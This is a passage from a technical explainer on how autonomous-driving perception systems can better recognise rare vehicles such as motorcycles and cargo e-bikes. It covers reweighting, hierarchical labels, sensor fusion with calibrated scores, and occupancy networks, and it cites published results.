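Simpler methods may work nearly as well as generating images. For rare traffic signs, *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation* (2026) found that generated images multiplied average precision (AP) by 1.23 to 7.40, depending on how much real data was available. Cutting signs out of one picture and pasting them into another achieved most of that improvement. Generated images had the clearest advantage on some of the hardest signs.

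An average can also understate how much synthetic data helps with rare vehicles. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) kept the parts of Cityscapes images that were difficult for a network and generated new surroundings. Average IoU rose by 2.6 points, but bus IoU rose by as much as 11.9 points and truck IoU by 5.0.

### Giving rare classes more weight

Reweighting multiplies the penalty for errors on a rare class by some number w. It costs nothing in data and counteracts the tendency of common classes to dominate the loss. For an image that shows a motorcycle with probability p and a bicycle otherwise, the expected loss is lowest when the network's output for "motorcycle" is:

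q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

Suppose a dataset has 100 motorcycles and 1,000 bicycles, and 40 of the motorcycles look exactly like 100 of the bicycles. The network can identify all the others. For the ambiguous images, p is 40/140, or 0.29. With w = 1, the network labels them all "bicycle". With w = 5, q rises to 0.67 and it labels them all "motorcycle".

| Weight on motorcycles | Motorcycle recall | Motorcycle precision | Bicycle recall | Total errors |
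|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 40 |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 90% | 100 |

The network finds every motorcycle but makes more than twice as many errors. That is worthwhile only if mislabelling a motorcycle does more than 2.5 times as much harm as mislabelling a bicycle. For ambiguous images like these, a developer could get the same result without retraining by using the label-shift correction.

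Resampling shows the network rare examples more often, which has much the same effect as weighting them more heavily. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known version that repeats lidar scans containing rare objects and pastes those objects into other scans. It works well for moderately rare classes such as bicycles, but not for strollers or debris, because repeating the few available examples doesn't show the network how others in the same class might look.

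Weighting and resampling suit a class like "motorcycle", which usually has thousands of training examples but too little weight in the loss. Neither helps a model recognize cargo e-bikes if its training data contains none.

### Pretraining and detectors that take words

A network pretrained on a huge collection of images may already have features for objects that are rare in driving data. An open-vocabulary detector, such as the GroundingDINO model that Stein and colleagues fine-tuned, also has no fixed list of classes. It compares the features of each part of the image with the features of written words, so a developer can add a class such as "cargo e-bike" by typing its name.

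Rare road objects remain difficult for detectors trained only on driving data. Ma and colleagues tested detectors on all 18 classes in their version of *nuScenes*, including strollers and debris. CCF, a recent camera-and-lidar detector, scored 79.8% mAP on common classes and 9.2% on rare ones. Their own system paired a lidar detector with a separate camera detector, which can learn from large image collections that have no matching lidar. It scored 57.0% mAP over all classes, 9.9 points more than CCF. This gain reflects both broader training and a different way of merging the sensors, so it doesn't measure the effect of pretraining alone.

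Pretraining doesn't teach a detector the developer's own rules for classifying vehicles. *Accurate classification for Automatic Vehicle Type Recognition based on ensemble classifiers*, by Shvai, Hasnat and colleagues, compares a detector trained on COCO with a network trained on toll images, using images from French toll booths. On the images where the COCO detector found a vehicle, it recognised 93.4% of motorcycles and 69.9% of cars, compared with 99.3% and 99.5% for the toll network. The toll company's rules probably explain much of the gap for cars, since the classes that the researchers counted as cars include vehicles up to three metres high, and a COCO detector may well call a tall van a truck.

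Vision-language models also confuse vehicles that look alike. Tsujimoto found that they often mixed up construction vehicles and trucks. As a result, a search aimed partly at construction vehicles gave an AP of 8.5% for that class, slightly below the 8.8% from random scenes. These models are slower than a detector, but speed matters less for sorting recordings in a data centre than for identifying a rider from a moving car.

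### Letting the system answer "two-wheeler"

A softmax classifier with separate classes for bicycles and motorcycles has to divide its confidence between them even when it can't distinguish them. A hierarchical classifier can instead predict a broader class that covers both. Zwemer, Wijnhoven and de With built a hierarchical detector for traffic cameras in *SSD-ML* (2020).

SSD-ML is based on SSD, a standard detector that checks thousands of preset boxes in an image and uses softmax to choose between the classes and "background". SSD-ML splits this choice into separate yes-or-no questions. One output estimates whether a box contains any vehicle. Others estimate whether the vehicle is a car, a truck or a bus, whether a car is a van, and whether a truck is articulated or single-unit. To get the confidence in a narrow label, the software multiplies its value by those of the broader labels above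 it. If a box scores 0.95 for "vehicle", 0.9 for "car" and 0.6 for "van", the confidence in "van" is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.51. If the threshold is 0.7, the system can still label the vehicle a car, because the confidence in "car" is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86.

Separate questions also let researchers combine datasets that use different labels. During training, the software skips any question that can't be answered from an image's label. Zwemer and colleagues had 20,750 images from 12 European locations, in which nobody had labelled vans separately from cars. They added the Chinese dataset UA-DETRAC and the North American MIO-TCD, which both have van labels. The table shows AP on the European test images, in per cent.

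| Class | Trained on European images | Trained on all three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| Truck | 97.7 | 93.4 |
| Bus | 85.6 | 84.4 |
| Van | 2.9 | 62.2 |
| Single-unit truck | 84.8 | 48.3 |
| Articulated truck | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Average | 77.2 | 78.6 |

The system learned to recognise European vans from foreign examples, but every other class got worse. The average over all six classes rose by only 1.4 points, entirely because of vans, while the average over the other five fell by about 10 points. The decline was largest for single-unit trucks, a class that in MIO-TCD includes excavators and tractors. A hierarchy lets developers combine datasets that classify vehicles at different levels of detail, but it can't reconcile datasets in which the same class name covers different things.

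The 1.4 points also don't measure the effect of the hierarchy, because both columns are results from SSD-ML. Zwemer and colleagues did compare SSD-ML with ordinary SSD at detecting vehicles of any class, and AP rose from 90.5% with SSD to 96.4% with SSD-ML. They attribute the gain mainly to a better choice of background examples, including a rule that stops the training software from treating unlabelled vehicles as background.

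The experiment didn't test two-wheelers. The researchers removed bicycles from the data and used motorcycles only to train the "any vehicle" output. But applying the design to two-wheelers would be simple. A blurred rider might score 0.95 for "vehicle", 0.9 for "two-wheeler" and 0.5 for "motorcycle". Multiplying the scores would give confidences of 0.86 for "two-wheeler" and 0.43 for "motorcycle". A cargo e-bike that fit neither "motorcycle" nor "bicycle" well could still be correctly labeled "two-wheeler".

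How much a "two-wheeler" label would help depends on which errors a system makes. It would have prevented only about a sixth of EDeN's errors on two-wheelers. The planner would also need a way to handle that label, such as allowing for both a bicycle's speed and a motorcycle's, which would make the car more hesitant.

Ma and colleagues train their detector with a hierarchy of three labels for each object, for example "child", "pedestrian" and "object", so that rare classes share features with common ones. They also propose a version of AP in which a detection doesn't count as false if the object belongs to a closely related class. They reason that a car that mistakes a child for an adult is safer than one that doesn't detect the child at all.

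### Adding another sensor

A second sensor can sometimes supply detail that a camera misses. The clearest result for motorcycles comes from Shvai and colleagues' study of toll booths, where optical sensors measured each vehicle's height and counted its axles, and a camera photographed it. The researchers trained two networks on the photographs, then trained another program to combine the networks' outputs with the sensor readings. The table gives recall in per cent, and its camera column shows the better of the two networks.

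| Toll class | Exit sensor | Camera | Sensors and camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 metres high | 45.3 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 to 3 metres | 86.1 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Over 3 metres, two axles | 29.2 | 92.7 | 97.6 |
| Over 3 metres, more than two axles | 96.5 | 69.5 | 94.9 |
| Motorcycles | 82.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| All vehicles | 52.8 | 95.7 | 99.0 |

The combined system missed only one of 964 motorcycles, and it labelled nothing else "motorcycle". Nearly all of that gain came from the camera, which recognised 957 motorcycles on its own. The sensors helped most with heavy vehicles, whose rear axles are often hidden in photos taken from the front. On vehicles with more than two axles, the combined system did slightly worse than the exit sensor alone.

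The sensors are probably better than these figures suggest. The pictures came from customer-service centres, and most showed vehicles that the entry sensor could not classify with confidence, which favours the camera in the comparison. The toll classes also don't include bicycles, so the camera was not tested on telling them from motorcycles.

In the experiment, adding a different kind of sensor helped much more than adding another network. Seven networks scored between 94.8% and 95.7% alone, and between 98.5% and 99.0% with the optical sensors. Once the better network was combined with the sensors, adding the second network gained less than 0.1 points. The full system took 63 milliseconds per image on an old graphics processor, about twice as long as the better network alone. The extra cost was small because the booths already had cameras.

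A car's lidar is good at locating objects, and its cameras are good at recognising them. Ma and colleagues run a separate detector on each, project the lidar boxes onto the camera image and match the two sets. Discarding lidar detections that the camera detector didn't support raised mAP by 3.2 points. Combining the two detectors' scores worked better still, provided the researchers calibrated the scores first.

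Calibration matters when combining sensors because an overconfident detector can outweigh a more accurate one. Suppose motorcycles and bicycles are equally common and the sensors' errors are independent. If the camera gives "motorcycle" a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the lidar gives it 0.6 (1.5 to 1), multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. But if an overconfident lidar detector gives "bicycle" 0.95 for the same rider, the combined odds of "motorcycle" fall to 4 to 19, or a probability of 0.17.

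This may be part of why Tesla removed radar from its cars. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports Karpathy's claim that the camera-only version of Autopilot had higher precision and recall than the earlier version, which combined sensors. That was the company's own comparison of two versions of its software, so it isn't a controlled test of whether radar helps. Adding a sensor can make a system less accurate if its data is combined badly with the rest, but that is a reason to combine the data properly.

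A car can also combine several frames from one camera. If each frame gives odds of 2 to 1 for "motorcycle" and the frames are independent, five frames give odds of 32 to 1. Successive frames are nearly identical, though, so combining them helps mainly when the rider gets closer or turns. The software also has to keep its earlier evidence when the label changes. Uber changed its software to do this after the Tempe crash.

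### When sensors fail together

The benefit of a second sensor depends mainly on how often it fails in the same situations as the first. For example, if a camera and a lidar each miss 1 rider in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same rider in 1 of 10,000 cases. If the lidar instead misses 30% of the riders that the camera misses, that rises to 30 in 10,000.

Bad weather can make cameras and lidar fail together. Vassilev and colleagues point out that systems combining the two still perform inconsistently in heavy rain, fog, snow and poor light. Raindrops interfere with lidar, and fog can hide an object from the camera when the lidar also has trouble detecting it. Distance affects both sensors too, because they record less detail of a rider who is far away. Weather affects radar less, so its failures should overlap less with the camera's.

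A gap in the training data that both detectors share is harder to fix with hardware. If developers train both on the same drives and the same list of classes, and neither includes cargo e-bikes, both detectors may label one "bicycle". Combining their scores will then only raise the system's confidence in that label.

### Avoiding an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. In 2017 Heather Knight, a Stanford researcher, estimated from a drive in a Tesla that Autopilot classified about 30% of other cars and 1% of cyclists. But she told Fortune (2017) that the car may still detect objects it fails to classify. Her figures were impressions from the car's display, and the software has changed completely since, but the distinction between detecting and classifying an object still holds.

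Occupancy detection builds on this idea. DeepDataMiningLearning's *Tesla Perception Stack & Its Research Lineage* describes a network that estimates whether a given position around the car is occupied. The related occupancy flow method also predicts how the occupied regions will move. The planner then keeps the car out of any region that is occupied or soon will be.

Occupancy networks handle novel classes better than any of the other changes, because a mobility scooter, an overturned truck and a horse-drawn carriage all take up space, whatever their label. Unlike an ordinary detector, an occupancy network can learn about unlabelled objects from lidar, which records that something is there without anyone having to name it. The network estimates flow from observed movement, so it doesn't need to assume that bicycles follow lanes, the assumption that misled Uber's software in Tempe.

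Dividing a space 80 metres square and 6 metres high into 20-centimetre cells produces 4.8 million cells, so some designs save computing time by evaluating only the positions the planner queries. Larger cells also save time but blur thin objects such as a bicycle seen from behind. The network still has to do a simple form of classification, distinguishing solid objects from spray, exhaust and drifting plastic bags, or the car will brake unnecessarily.

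The main objection is that knowing the class helps predict where a rider will go next. Suppose the car measures a two-wheeler moving at 5 metres per second, and that a bicycle can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and a motorcycle at 4. The table shows how far each could travel.

| Time ahead | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5.5 m | 7 m | 1.5 m |
| 3 seconds | 19.5 m | 33 m | 13.5 m |

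A system that detects only occupied space and motion, without labeling the vehicle, can handle emergency braking in the next second almost as well as one that does. The label matters a lot when the planner has to decide whether to turn across a rider's path. Without it, the planner must either treat every rider as a motorcyclist and wait for every cyclist, or treat every rider as a cyclist and sometimes pull out in front of a motorcycle. The label matters even more when the rider is standing still, because there is no motion to extrapolate.

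The two approaches work well together. The car can brake for anything solid in its path and use the label only to refine its longer-term predictions, allowing for a wide range of speeds when the label is uncertain. Confusing motorcycles and bicycles could still cause an awkward wait or a badly judged turn, but it couldn't make the car ignore a rider directly ahead.
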